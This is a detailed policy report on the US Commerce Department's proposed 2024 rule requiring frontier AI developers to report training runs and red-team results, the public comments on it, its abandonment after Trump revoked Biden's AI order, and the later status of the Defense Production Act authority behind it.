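Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, federal agencies must estimate how long their questionnaires take to answer and must get approval for them from the White House budget office. BIS planned to use its existing approval for industrial surveys. It estimated that the AI reports would take 5,000 hours a year "aggregated across all new respondents", and considered this addition too small to require changing the approved totals.

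The average time each company would spend on reporting depends on how many companies report. With 15, the top of BIS's range, the average is 333 hours a year, or about 83 hours per quarterly round. One employee working 40 hours a week would need a little over eight weeks a year to do this. With five companies, the average rises to 1,000 hours a year, or 250 per round, which would take the same employee 25 weeks a year.

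An average of 333 hours per company is the lowest consistent with BIS's range, because dividing the 5,000-hour total among fewer than 15 companies gives each a larger share. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) instead treats 333 hours as the maximum that BIS expected from each company. BIS did not explain how it calculated the total. Since 5,000 does not divide evenly by 15, BIS may have started from another assumption, such as ten companies at 500 hours each. The phrase "new respondents" could also exclude companies that had already answered the January survey, in which case the total for all companies would have been higher.

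The Chamber's description of the work is more helpful than its arithmetic. It expected companies to need help from lawyers and from the people who manage computing infrastructure, build models, evaluate and red-team them, and forecast customers' demand for computing. If these five groups split 83 hours equally, each would have about 17 hours a quarter. That seems too little for a first report, for which a company would have to describe all its security measures and test results and have lawyers check every answer. It is more plausible for a later report that lists only changes.

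All three associations told BIS that the estimate was too low, but none offered its own figure. The hours would also have varied widely from year to year. The company in the example would have answered up to three sets of questions in 2025 and sent four short emails in 2026.

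## How industry and other commenters responded

Most of the organizations that published their comments accepted that the government should collect some information about the largest AI models, and several wanted BIS to collect far more than it had proposed. The trade associations that called BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours too low did not ask it to drop the reporting rule. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation was the clearest opponent of the whole idea and had objected since shortly after Biden signed the order.

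Americans for Prosperity first responded on 14 November 2023, complaining that the order seemed to impose reporting requirements even on developers that had no contract with the government. Thomas Kimbrell, an analyst at the foundation, said that if anyone was to regulate AI, it should be Congress. His colleague James Czerniawski warned that Biden risked slowing economic growth and letting China narrow the American lead. Czerniawski was referring to the whole order. The reporting duty alone seems unlikely to have had such an effect, since it did not require anyone to delay a model.

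### The comments of autumn 2024

BIS accepted comments on its proposed rule (docket BIS-2024-0047) from 11 September to 11 October 2024. Mayer Brown (2024) told clients that the agency was particularly interested in the frequency of notifications, the collection and storage of information, and the technical thresholds.

The large developers, cloud providers and chip makers seem to have left the public argument to trade associations. CCIA (*Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association*, 2024), SIIA (2024) and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce all sought lighter duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia do not appear to have publicized comments of their own. They may have filed some on the docket, so none of them can be counted as a supporter, an opponent or a non-filer.

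Two organizations that work on open source commented under their own names: Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, and Hugging Face (2024), which hosts AI models for other developers. Mozilla welcomed BIS's work but wanted clearer terms and more attention to open-source projects. Nonprofits concerned with AI safety were the rule's main supporters.

An agency normally answers comments when it issues a final rule. BIS never issued one, so replies to these objections have to come from its proposal and the rule's supporters.

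### How often companies should report

CCIA and SIIA proposed reports every six or twelve months, and the Chamber wanted them only once a year. CCIA said quarterly reports would burden BIS as well, because its staff would have to review large amounts of information quickly. CCIA also asked for 60 days instead of 30 to answer BIS's questions, and SIIA worried about start-ups.

Few start-ups can afford a training run above 10^26 operations, so the worry about them was misplaced. For the companies that can, Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) called the cost of compliance minimal compared with the cost of developing the models. This holds even at $500 an hour and ten times BIS's average of 333 hours a year, when reporting would add less than 3 percent to the cost of one training run at the threshold. The associations'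 argument about time was stronger than their argument about money, because only a few people in each company understand its security measures and test results well enough to describe them.

Annual reports would have left a large gap, however. Suppose a company filed every 15 January and described its plans for the next six months. If it decided in March to train a model from August to October, BIS would not learn of the training until the following January, after it had ended. Reports every six months would have been a reasonable compromise. MIRI supported the quarterly schedule but seems to have regarded six months as the longest acceptable interval, and CCIA and SIIA were willing to report that often. MIRI also suggested tying the interval to the typical length of a large training run, so that companies would report more often if runs became shorter.

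Supporters were more concerned about events between filing dates. In its *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, Encode Justice, a youth organization that campaigns on AI, cited press reports that a leading developer had given its safety team nine days to test a new model. The team reviewed the model again after its release and judged it unsafe. Encode Justice calculated that under the quarterly schedule, BIS might not have learned of this for two and a half months.

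Other nonprofits had similar worries. Chaudhry (2024) wrote *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* for the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, also wanted faster notice, as did the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*.

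| Commenter | What should prompt an extra report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | An unplanned decision to train a model above the threshold | For example, one business week |
| Chaudhry | An unforeseen dual-use capability | One week after discovery |
| Palisade Research | A major capability improvement with imminent implications for national defense | Five days |
| Encode Justice | A request from BIS within two weeks of a large training run, or in the two weeks before a release | None given |
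| IAPS | A request from BIS, for example after a sudden breakthrough | None given |

MIRI's version would have been the easiest to apply, because a company knows when it has decided to train a model. Under Chaudhry's version, a capability was unforeseen if nobody would reasonably have expected it from the company's planned activities. A developer that expected its next model to be better at everything could argue that nothing was unforeseen. Under Encode Justice's proposal, if BIS sent questions two weeks before a release and allowed the usual 30 days, the answers could arrive two weeks after the release. BIS could already send a survey whenever it had a proper purpose, but it lacked a way to get answers quickly.

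### The six-month forecast

None of the three trade associations asked BIS to drop the requirement to report plans. Mozilla asked BIS to define "planned", giving as examples an early-stage idea at a start-up and a project that nobody has the resources to carry out. It warned that without a definition, cautious companies would send BIS notifications that neither side needed. BIS could have solved this by tying the reporting requirement to a definite commitment, such as an approved budget or a reservation for the chips. BIS would have had less advance notice, but companies would have known when they had to file.

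MIRI agreed that developers cannot know everything they will do in the next six months, but it wanted BIS to keep the forecast requirement and track how accurate each company's predictions were.

Palisade Research also wanted a different kind of forecast, in which companies would estimate when they or others would develop models with specific dangerous capabilities, such as making biological weapons much easier for non-experts to build. Officials preparing defenses would have found these estimates useful, but they are a weaker basis for a legal duty. A company knows whether it has booked 50,000 chips for June, but it can only give an opinion on what AI will be able to do in 2027, and the First Amendment protects companies more strongly against being forced to state opinions than facts.

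Chaudhry asked that a company's first notification summarize its applicable activities and safety measures up to that date, and that later ones describe changes to those measures. This would have removed some of the doubt about whether companies had to report on completed work, and given BIS a baseline for judging later reports.

### Secrecy and data security

Trade associations and safety groups agreed that ordinary email was a poor way to send this information. SIIA objected to the common practice of encrypting an attachment and emailing the password separately, since an intruder with access to the inbox may find both. It suggested a secure web portal like the one the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency uses for software companies' security declarations, with the reports kept in an isolated system. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, recommended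 end-to-end encryption in its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024). BIS would publish an encryption key for its reporting address, and only the holder of the matching private key could read the messages. The Center for AI Policy proposed an encrypted file-sharing service.

These improvements would have been easy to make, and BIS had good reason to adopt one of them. Its proposal relied on legal protection, which deters officials from leaking information but does little to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing it. Information about the leading developers' security measures, all held in one place, would have been an obvious target.

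CCIA and the Chamber also asked BIS to exempt the reports from Freedom of Information Act requests, and SIIA asked it to clarify whether they would be exempt. BIS could answer that the act's existing exemptions already protected the reports. An explicit sentence in the rule would have had no downside for BIS, though it would mostly have been a reassurance.

Other commenters wanted BIS to share more. Mozilla hoped BIS would warn AI companies and open-source developers about the threats and vulnerabilities it learned of. IAPS suggested BIS might sort through the reports and pass on information critical to safety. Both ideas conflicted with what the associations wanted, and section 705 would have limited them too. BIS might have been able to publish a general warning about a type of attack, but it could not normally have published one company's account of being attacked.

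To balance these demands, MIRI proposed three levels of confidentiality. The highest would cover security measures, the location of model weights and "algorithmic secrets", meaning discoveries that could let others build powerful models much faster. The middle level would cover information that BIS could share with selected agencies such as the US AI Safety Institute, including the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. The lowest would cover information that would do little harm if made public. MIRI added that the sensitivity of the data should not be an excuse for reporting less of it.

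### Compute as the trigger

The Center for Data Innovation (2024), part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, made the main case against compute thresholds. It thought that data on the AI industry would help the government understand the country's capabilities and vulnerabilities, but it objected that training compute would select the wrong models. Some models that take a great deal of compute pose little threat, while a model that takes less may perform better and be more dangerous. The center therefore wanted BIS to set thresholds for performance and revise them as AI improved. It noted that the AI Safety Institute, which was also part of Commerce, had issued draft guidelines in July 2024 that assessed a model's risk by its capabilities, so the two agencies would be using different standards.

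The center was right that compute predicts danger poorly, and most of the rule's supporters agreed. MIRI called compute an imperfect measure but the best available. Encode Justice wanted BIS to move away from it as soon as a better measure existed, and the Center for AI Policy supported using it as an interim threshold.

A performance threshold could not have given BIS advance notice of training runs, because a developer cannot test a model before training it. The AI Safety Institute's guidelines were meant to help developers manage their models' risks, which is a different task from deciding who must report to the government. A performance threshold would also have required every developer to run tests to find out whether it was covered, whereas a company that has used 10^23 operations already knows it is far below 10^26. Someone would have had to choose those tests, and SIIA warned BIS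 that popular benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, were imperfect and open to gaming, and that the science of testing for dangerous capabilities was at an early stage.

BIS could have kept the compute threshold for planned training and also required a report on any finished model that performed well on an agreed test of, for example, hacking ability. This would have covered the efficient but dangerous models that concerned the Center for Data Innovation, but more developers would have had to run tests.

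Commenters also disagreed about which direction the threshold should move. MIRI cited an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take only 1.25 × 10^25 two years later, so MIRI thought BIS might have to lower the threshold. Mozilla and Encode Justice both recommended reviewing the thresholds every six months. Mozilla wanted to keep the rule from covering a growing number of smaller developers.

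CCIA and SIIA accepted compute as the trigger and asked for a consistent way to measure it. They recommended the principles that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, had published after BIS sent its January survey. CCIA also asked that the rule list activities that did not count as training. Both requests were sensible because a company's total could depend heavily on whether it counted repeated calculations or abandoned runs.

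Encode Justice found a flaw in the lower threshold for biological models, which applied to models trained "primarily" on biological data. If "primarily" means more than half, a model trained on 100 units of data, 60 of them biological, would count, but a model trained on 200 units, 80 of them biological, would not, even though it learned from more biological data. Encode Justice suggested defining the required percentage or setting a limit on the total amount of biological data, and acknowledged that both options had drawbacks. BIS had already moved these models to a separate survey, where it would have faced the same problem.

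### Open models and universities

Mozilla asked what the rule would require of an American programmer who contributes in her spare time to an open-source AI project that later crosses the threshold. She may not know who started the project, where they live or what they plan to do next. The Center for Data Innovation saw a related problem in the questions about who owns and possesses model weights, since an open project may have no clear owner. Its contributors may also have no lawyers or administrative staff. The center feared that reporting duties would discourage people from taking part. It asked BIS to adjust the duties for open models but did not specify how.

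The proposed rule dealt with more of this than either comment acknowledged. It required reports from whoever conducted a training run above 10^26 operations, so a volunteer who improved the code or fine-tuned the finished model would normally have had nothing to report. Such a run also needs tens of thousands of chips, and the company or institution that pays for them is the natural one to file. The objection would be stronger if volunteers could train a model of this size by pooling their own computers. BIS could have covered the ordinary cases in a page of guidance, which is roughly what Mozilla wanted. Mozilla suggested consulting the Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains a definition of open-source AI.

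Mozilla also thought that BIS's cybersecurity questions assumed that developers keep their code private. Once a developer publishes its weights, nobody needs to steal them, and outside scrutiny can help find flaws. But the weights are still secret before release. Security during training also matters for open models, because tampering at that stage would affect every copy that people later downloaded.

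Commenters wrote less about universities, even though BIS's definition of a company included academic institutions. Mozilla said that research institutions might not know BIS or have the resources to analyze its rules. Encode Justice supported the proposal partly because it would not cover small entities. That was true of the general threshold, but universities had more reason to worry about the separate survey of biological models, which had a much lower threshold that a university could reach.

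### What BIS could ask

In its proposed rule, BIS listed four topics it would ask about and reserved the right to ask about others. CCIA wanted a predictable questionnaire limited to essential information, and asked BIS to draft it through an open consultation and consult again before changing it. SIIA wanted BIS to collect only what it needed for national defense, and warned that too much data would make the reports less useful. The Center for AI Policy, which supported the rule, also asked BIS to clarify what information it required.

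Encode Justice replied that BIS's freedom to change its questions would stop the rule from becoming obsolete after two or three generations of models. This is a good reason to keep the details out of the regulation, but not to make companies guess what BIS will ask next quarter. A published questionnaire, with notice of any changes, would have addressed both concerns.

SIIA wanted BIS to ask fewer questions but allow longer answers to some, so that companies could explain that they often put safeguards in the application built around a model as well as in the model itself. It thought BIS should ask whether a company had the right safeguards instead of focusing on a "pause" in development, and should recognize that outside evaluators do not usually decide whether a model is fit for release. These comments, and SIIA's reference to "the set of benchmarks collected" on models' general performance,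 suggest that its members had seen questions about pausing, outside evaluators and benchmark scores in the unpublished survey of January 2024.

METR thought the proposed regulation was too vague about red-team testing. BIS had left the order's four testing topics out of the regulation's text, and METR asked BIS to include them. METR also pointed out an awkward phrase about measures "to improve performance on these red-team tests". Better performance on a test of how well a model helps someone develop a biological weapon would mean that the model is more dangerous.

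METR suggested specific measures for the questionnaire, such as scores on a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges and studies comparing how well people plan biological attacks with and without a model's help. Companies would also describe the test conditions, including how experienced the participants were and whether the developer had trained the model to refuse harmful requests. BIS could then have compared companies' results much more easily. METR expected new tests to supplement or replace those on its list, which partly answers SIIA's worry about relying on benchmarks.

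Chaudhry asked for the raw data from red-team tests and for anonymous profiles of the testers, covering their expertise and any financial ties to the developer. He argued that averages can hide rare but serious results. If a model gives useless instructions for making a pathogen in 99 attempts and accurate ones in the hundredth, the average looks reassuring despite the one dangerous answer. But collecting the raw data would have required BIS to store that answer. As a fallback, he suggested reporting the range and distribution of results, which would have given BIS most of the benefit with much less risk.

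Mozilla wanted questions about training data and tests for bias, which would have been hard to justify under a law about national defense. MIRI's long list of suggestions included each cluster's chips, its electricity use, and the steps for shutting it down in an emergency. To support the last suggestion, MIRI cited a fire at a French data center where it took three hours to turn off the electricity.

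More questions would not have helped if companies gave misleading answers. Chaudhry, IAPS and Palisade Research all proposed a way for employees to report directly to BIS. Palisade also wanted companies to confirm that their non-disclosure agreements did not prevent this, and BIS to interview selected employees every quarter. Chaudhry also proposed a national registry of large collections of AI chips, with reports from chip makers on large purchases and identity checks on American cloud customers. The registry could have identified a developer that failed to report, but an employee channel would have been much cheaper to try first, since the registry would have extended a rule for perhaps 15 companies to many of their suppliers and customers.

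### The case for withdrawing the rule

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation asked BIS on 7 October 2024 to withdraw the proposal. It disputed the government's legal authority and argued that the requirements would burden developers with red tape, deter innovation and put sensitive proprietary information at risk. It also objected that the reporting duty would continue indefinitely. Kimbrell said the government should instead seek voluntary cooperation from companies, which he thought had worked with earlier technologies.

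The foundation's argument about burden was weak for companies that spend tens of millions of dollars on a single training run, but its argument about trade secrets was more serious. Leaked reports could have revealed a developer's training plans to competitors and its security arrangements to thieves. That risk depended heavily on how BIS stored the reports and how much detail it demanded, and other commenters had offered practical ways to reduce it. Under voluntary cooperation, companies would not have had to hand over secrets, but BIS would have learned nothing from developers that declined to cooperate.

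The Center for AI Policy, which supported the reporting requirements, urged Congress to authorize them explicitly. The foundation had also said in 2023 that any AI regulation should come from Congress, though it presumably wanted a different law from the one the center sought.

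## What ended in January 2025 and what did not

In December 2023, about nine months before BIS proposed its reporting rule, Donald Trump told a rally in Iowa that he would cancel Biden's order on "Day One" and would also ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech (The Washington Times, 2024). According to Fortune (2024), he had begun signaling his intention to cancel the order soon after Biden signed it. The Republican Party included the promise in its July 2024 platform, calling the order "dangerous" and complaining that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI.

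The platform did not mention compute thresholds. Defense One (2024) noted that the order the party wanted to repeal included the duty to share safety test results under the Defense Production Act. Of the platform's complaints, only the one about innovation had much to do with that duty. BIS wanted to know who held a model's weights and whether the model could help someone build a weapon, and neither question has an obvious political slant.

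Adam Thierer, a technology policy fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, raised an objection that fits the reporting duty better. In the institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, he argued that the White House "should not have tried to make AI laws by executive decree". Congress had authorized the government to collect information on industry but had never voted on a reporting threshold for AI models. Time reported that the pledge worried some AI experts. They had reason to worry about how long the reporting scheme would last, since a president can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature.

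### The orders of 20 and 23 January

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, as he had promised. It was one of 78 orders and memoranda revoked by Executive Order 14148, which is reproduced in full in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The opening section gave general reasons for the revocations, criticizing diversity programs, border policy and climate regulation, but did not mention AI. Trump also told the directors of the White House's Domestic Policy Council and National Economic Council to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate.

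Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which dealt only with AI. His staff wrote in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (White House, 2025), that this second order revoked Biden's, and Trump repeated the claim in a December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). Both were wrong about the date. Executive Order 14179 calls Biden's order "revoked" but contains no clause that revokes it. Trump gave the correct order and date in a letter to the Speaker of the House on 17 March 2025.

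Executive Order 14179 did, however, require Trump's science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser to immediately review all "policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions" that agencies had taken under Biden's order. They had to identify any that might conflict with a new policy of sustaining and enhancing American dominance in AI. The agency responsible would then suspend, revise or rescind the action, or propose to do so, as far as the law allowed. If that took time, the agency had to offer every available exemption in the meantime.

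This review covered the January 2024 survey and the proposed reporting rule, because BIS had cited Biden's order as the reason for each. Trump mentioned neither, and the only documents he singled out for revision were two White House budget office memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI. He did not require the reviewers to publish their findings.

### The reasons for repeal

In its fact sheet, the White House called Biden's requirements for AI companies "unnecessarily burdensome" and said they would likely stifle innovation and threaten American technological leadership. It also accused Biden of imposing "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI". By December 2025, Trump was calling Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

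These criticisms are exaggerated when applied to the reporting duty, since Commerce could only ask questions and answering them would have cost large developers little. The complaint about government control makes more sense as a worry about the future, since officials who know about planned training runs are better placed to restrict them later. But such restrictions would have required new legal authority. The White House was also criticizing the whole order, most of which did not concern reporting.

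Eric Gastfriend, executive director of the AI policy nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Fortune (2025) that the second order was a "placeholder" until the administration had a full strategy. He also said agencies had already frozen work on Biden's AI policies after the revocation that Monday. If the freeze included BIS, work on the reporting rule stopped before Trump ordered the AI review.

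### The instruction, the thresholds and the statute

Biden's instruction to Commerce ended on 20 January 2025. The Secretary no longer had to require reports from developers and cluster owners, or to define and update the technical conditions for reporting.

The interim thresholds ended with the order because they existed only in its section 4.2(b). From then on, no amount of training compute and no cluster speed triggered a federal duty to report under this scheme.

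The rescission probably had little immediate effect on companies, because a developer owed a report only if BIS asked for one. Most of the companies that received the survey had presumably answered it months earlier, and few of them probably had a report due the week the order was rescinded. They did avoid the quarterly reports they would have owed if BIS had finished its rule.

Revocation did not affect the Defense Production Act, because only Congress can repeal or amend a statute. Both of Trump's orders also included a standard clause preserving agencies' legal authority. Section 705, Obama's 2012 delegation and BIS's survey regulations all remained in place. BIS could lawfully have sent AI developers a new survey on 21 January if it had a proper purpose under the act. A later president could reissue Biden's instruction to Commerce without a new law, provided Congress keeps the act in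 force.

Biden's plan for reports on foreign cloud customers relied on the order's other legal basis, IEEPA. Presidents must keep Congress informed about emergencies under that statute. In a March letter to the Speaker, Trump reported that he had revoked Biden's order but that the 2015 emergency over malicious cyber activity remained in effect, so the legal basis for rules on cloud providers survived too.

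### The survey and the companies' answers

The January 2024 survey was already over when Trump revoked the order. Revocation applies to the future, so it did not make the survey retroactively unlawful or entitle companies to get their answers back. The duty to answer came from section 705 and the BIS regulations, so BIS could in theory still have pursued a company that had ignored the survey, but the new administration had no interest in doing so.

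If BIS had told survey recipients to keep their answers up to date, revoking the order removed the president's reason for wanting the updates but did not automatically cancel BIS's request. A careful company would have asked for written confirmation that it could stop sending them.

BIS probably did not ask for anything more. Its annual report for fiscal year 2025, which covers the eight months after the revocation, mentions no second AI survey. BIS might have left out a follow-up letter to a single company, but a new round of compulsory reports from the whole industry seems very unlikely.

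Trump did not tell BIS in either order to delete or return the information it already held. Federal records law generally prevents agencies from destroying records without approval from the National Archives, so BIS probably still has that information.

The companies' answers also remained legally protected, because the confidentiality rules come from section 705(d) and BIS's regulations. The power to lift that protection in the interest of national defense passed to Trump. His administration could use the answers within the government, as Biden's had been able to, though by then they were about a year old.

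### The unfinished rule

BIS's proposed rule had no legal force before or after the revocation. BIS could still have tried to finalize it, because the legal authority it cited was the Defense Production Act. But BIS had described the rule in the Federal Register as a way to "carry out its obligations" under section 4.2(a) of Biden's order, which no longer existed. A final rule would have needed a new explanation of why the government wanted the reports, and BIS would have been wise to let the public comment on that explanation.

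Agencies list the rules they are working on in the Unified Agenda, a government-wide publication that normally appears twice a year. The spring 2025 edition still listed the AI reporting proposal (Regulation Identifier Number 0694-AJ55) under "Final Rule Stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), a trade-press article from that September. More than seven months after the revocation, the official schedule showed the rule as one step from completion.

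This is weak evidence that BIS meant to complete the reporting rule. The article marks new entries with an asterisk, and the rule has none, so BIS may simply have carried the entry over from an earlier edition. Two other entries at the same stage, one on the procedure for ending certain tariff investigations and one on an export license exception, are listed as withdrawn in a later summary of Commerce's agenda by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm.

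That summary does not include the AI reporting rule, even in its list of withdrawn rules. But the firm covered only rules that affect international trade, which may be why it left this one out. The Department of Commerce's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations* (2026), a notice published on 14 August 2026, announced the new edition without describing individual rules.

Commerce's broader plans suggest that nobody was working on the proposal. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal year 2026 listed BIS's three most important upcoming actions, which concerned AI export controls, copper tariffs and drones. The department also expected BIS to amend the group of regulations that includes the rules on industrial surveys, but the example it gave was the copper tariffs.

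BIS does not seem to have published a formal notice in the Federal Register withdrawing its proposal. As of February 2026, an online index that matches proposals with later documents listed none for this one. BIS could have withdrawn the proposal without a separate notice by changing its agenda entry, but more likely it left the proposal pending and stopped work on it.

Neither a pending proposal nor a withdrawn one requires companies to file anything. A pending proposal might be slightly more convenient for a future administration because BIS has already collected public comments. But those comments date from autumn 2024, so officials who wanted quarterly reports now would do better to start again.

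### Why a final rule would have been harder to remove

Trump could revoke Biden's order without warning or public comment because the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how agencies make rules, does not apply to the president. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* in 1992. Biden had not needed to ask for public comments before signing the order either.

A final agency rule is different because it binds the public directly. Under the APA, an agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments, consider them and explain its decision. The act defines rulemaking to include repealing a rule, so an agency normally has to follow the same steps to repeal one. There are exceptions, such as when an agency has good cause to act at once.

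Section 709 of the Defense Production Act exempts regulations under the act from the APA's rulemaking requirements, but it normally requires the agency to accept public comments for at least 30 days and respond to them in writing. BIS allowed exactly 30 days for comments on its proposed reporting rule in autumn 2024. If it had finished the rule before Trump took office, it would normally have needed another comment period to repeal it. The rule would also have contained its own thresholds, so it would have survived the loss of the ones in Biden's order.

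BIS had 101 days between the end of the comment period and the inauguration. Even if BIS had finished the rule in time, it might not have lasted. The Congressional Review Act lets Congress quickly overturn recent rules, and Republicans controlled both chambers in January 2025. BIS could also have announced that it would not enforce the rule while it worked on repealing it, as it did with another AI rule a few months later.

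### The AI diffusion rule

The reporting proposal was separate from the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump revoked Biden's order. People often confuse the two. BIS wrote both, and both used a threshold of 10^26 operations. According to the BIS summary, the diffusion rule tightened controls on exports of advanced chips and added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. A company that trained a model in Texas and kept the weights there would generally not have needed an export license, but the reporting proposal sought quarterly reports from such companies.

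The diffusion rule rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, not on the Defense Production Act or Biden's AI order, so Trump's revocation of the order did not cancel it. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). BIS considered the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler replacement, according to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* by the law firm Jenner & Block.

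A press release was not enough to repeal the rule. A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule remained legally in effect. Commerce told GAO that it had only begun to rescind the rule, which was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. Export rules can often skip the comment period, but Commerce still had to issue a new rule to remove the old one. It planned to use an interim final rule, which can take effect before the public comments.

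GAO also found that the announcement of non-enforcement was a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress. It compared the announcement to a federal credit union regulator's decision to stop requiring certain credit unions to report their income from overdraft fees. On that reasoning, if BIS had finished the AI reporting rule and then announced that companies could ignore it, BIS would probably have had to submit that announcement too.

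The withdrawal of a third BIS measure adds to the confusion. In March 2026, Commerce withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval to export AI chips anywhere in the world, as described in Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The withdrawal did not concern reports from American developers.

| BIS measure | What it covered | What happened to it |
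|---|---|---|
| Reporting proposal, September 2024 | Reports from American developers and cluster owners | BIS never finished it and apparently left it pending |
| AI diffusion rule, January 2025 | Exports of advanced chips and some model weights | BIS stopped enforcement in May 2025, but the rule was still legally in effect in May 2026 |
| Draft chip-permit rule, 2026 | Exports of AI chips worldwide | Commerce withdrew the draft in March 2026 |

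## Federal access to developers' information since the revocation

Revoking Biden's order left section 705 of the Defense Production Act in place, so in December 2026 federal officials could still have sent AI developers a mandatory survey to collect the same information. But section 705 expires unless Congress keeps renewing it, and the Trump administration has mostly preferred to ask developers for voluntary access to finished models.

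### Section 705's expiry date

Most of the Defense Production Act is temporary. Congress had renewed parts of it at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's briefing *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Section 705 is not among the four provisions that the briefing lists as permanent.

Section 705 therefore lapsed with the rest of the act after 30 September 2025. Congress revived it that November until 30 January 2026, and later extended it until 30 September 2026. During the lapse, BIS could not use the act to compel a company to answer a new survey. A company that had already broken the law by ignoring an earlier survey would still have been liable, because a general federal statute preserves penalties incurred under a temporary law before that law expires.

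The lapse in statutory authority would have complicated the quarterly reporting rule if BIS had finished it. One of the rule's four annual filing dates was 15 October, in the middle of the lapse. A regulation cannot impose a duty without a statute authorizing it, so a company could reasonably have waited until November to see whether Congress would act.

A lapse also raises the question of whether the answers companies gave in 2024 would stay confidential, because section 705(d), which protects them, is part of the section that expires. The answers would not suddenly have become public, because the Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential business information and a separate criminal law bars officials from disclosing trade secrets. But a company that had relied on section 705(d) would have had some reason to worry.

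In September 2026 Congress extended the act again, by only ten weeks. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) replaces "September 30, 2026" with "December 11, 2026" and makes no other change to the act. The extension was part of a stopgap funding law that President Trump signed on 2 September, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

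In early December, section 705 was still in force but due to expire within days. The White House budget office had sent Congress its requests for another stopgap running to 31 March 2027, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits* reports that lawmakers had not agreed on one by 1 December, partly because of a dispute over money for the war in Iran. A new stopgap would extend section 705 only if it included a line for the act, as September's did. Congress could also renew the act in the annual defense authorization bill, which it had used for the last renewal before the 2025 lapse, but that bill was unfinished too.

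Lapses are rare and can be short, but an earlier one lasted from October 1990 to August 1991. This uncertainty is a more serious weakness for permanent quarterly reporting than for a single survey, because the duty to report would stop whenever Congress missed a deadline, for reasons unrelated to AI.

### How H.R. 7688 would change the power

Representatives introduced a longer renewal, the DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688), on 25 February 2026. It would extend the DPA to 30 September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it on 15 April by 41 votes to none, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

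The bill would make three direct changes to the government's power to collect information. It would raise the maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000, both for refusing to provide information and for officials who break the confidentiality rule. It would also bar the president from using the power to obtain sensitive personal information, meaning information whose loss or disclosure could cause someone substantial harm, embarrassment, inconvenience or unfairness.

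The larger fine would matter to a small machine shop, but on Clark's assumptions it would be less than 0.2 percent of the cost of a training run at the 10^26 threshold.

The limit on personal information would have little effect on most of what BIS wanted to know, such as the size of a training run or the results of a red-team test. It could complicate questions about people, such as who at a company can copy the model weights and whether the company has checked their backgrounds. A company could answer with the number of employees with access and a description of the checks, but the bill might prevent BIS from demanding names and personal histories.

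H.R. 7688 could also strengthen the case for asking about AI. A demand under section 705 must serve the administration of the act, and critics doubted that AI reports did so. The bill would create a Subcommittee on Emerging Technology, within the committee that coordinates use of the act, to analyze how certain technologies affect activities essential to national defense. The subcommittee would choose the technologies, but it would have to consider AI, along with biotechnology, semiconductors and other fields. If it chose AI, BIS could argue that it needed developers' answers for an analysis Congress had ordered, which would be a simpler argument than the one it made in 2024.

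The bill would also add public health emergency preparedness to the act's definition of national defense. This would give the government a second basis, besides homeland security, for asking developers whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

The bill is more restrictive in another respect, because it would let the president use the act's power to put government orders first only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service describes this condition as applying to Title I, not to the collection of information in Title VII. BIS could therefore still send surveys when no emergency was in effect, but a survey whose only purpose was to prepare for Title I orders might then become harder to justify.

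None of these provisions would set a compute threshold or require AI developers to report anything. The Center for AI Policy asked Congress in 2024 to authorize AI reporting explicitly, but H.R. 7688 does not do that, according to the research service's summary.

### The ordinary power in use

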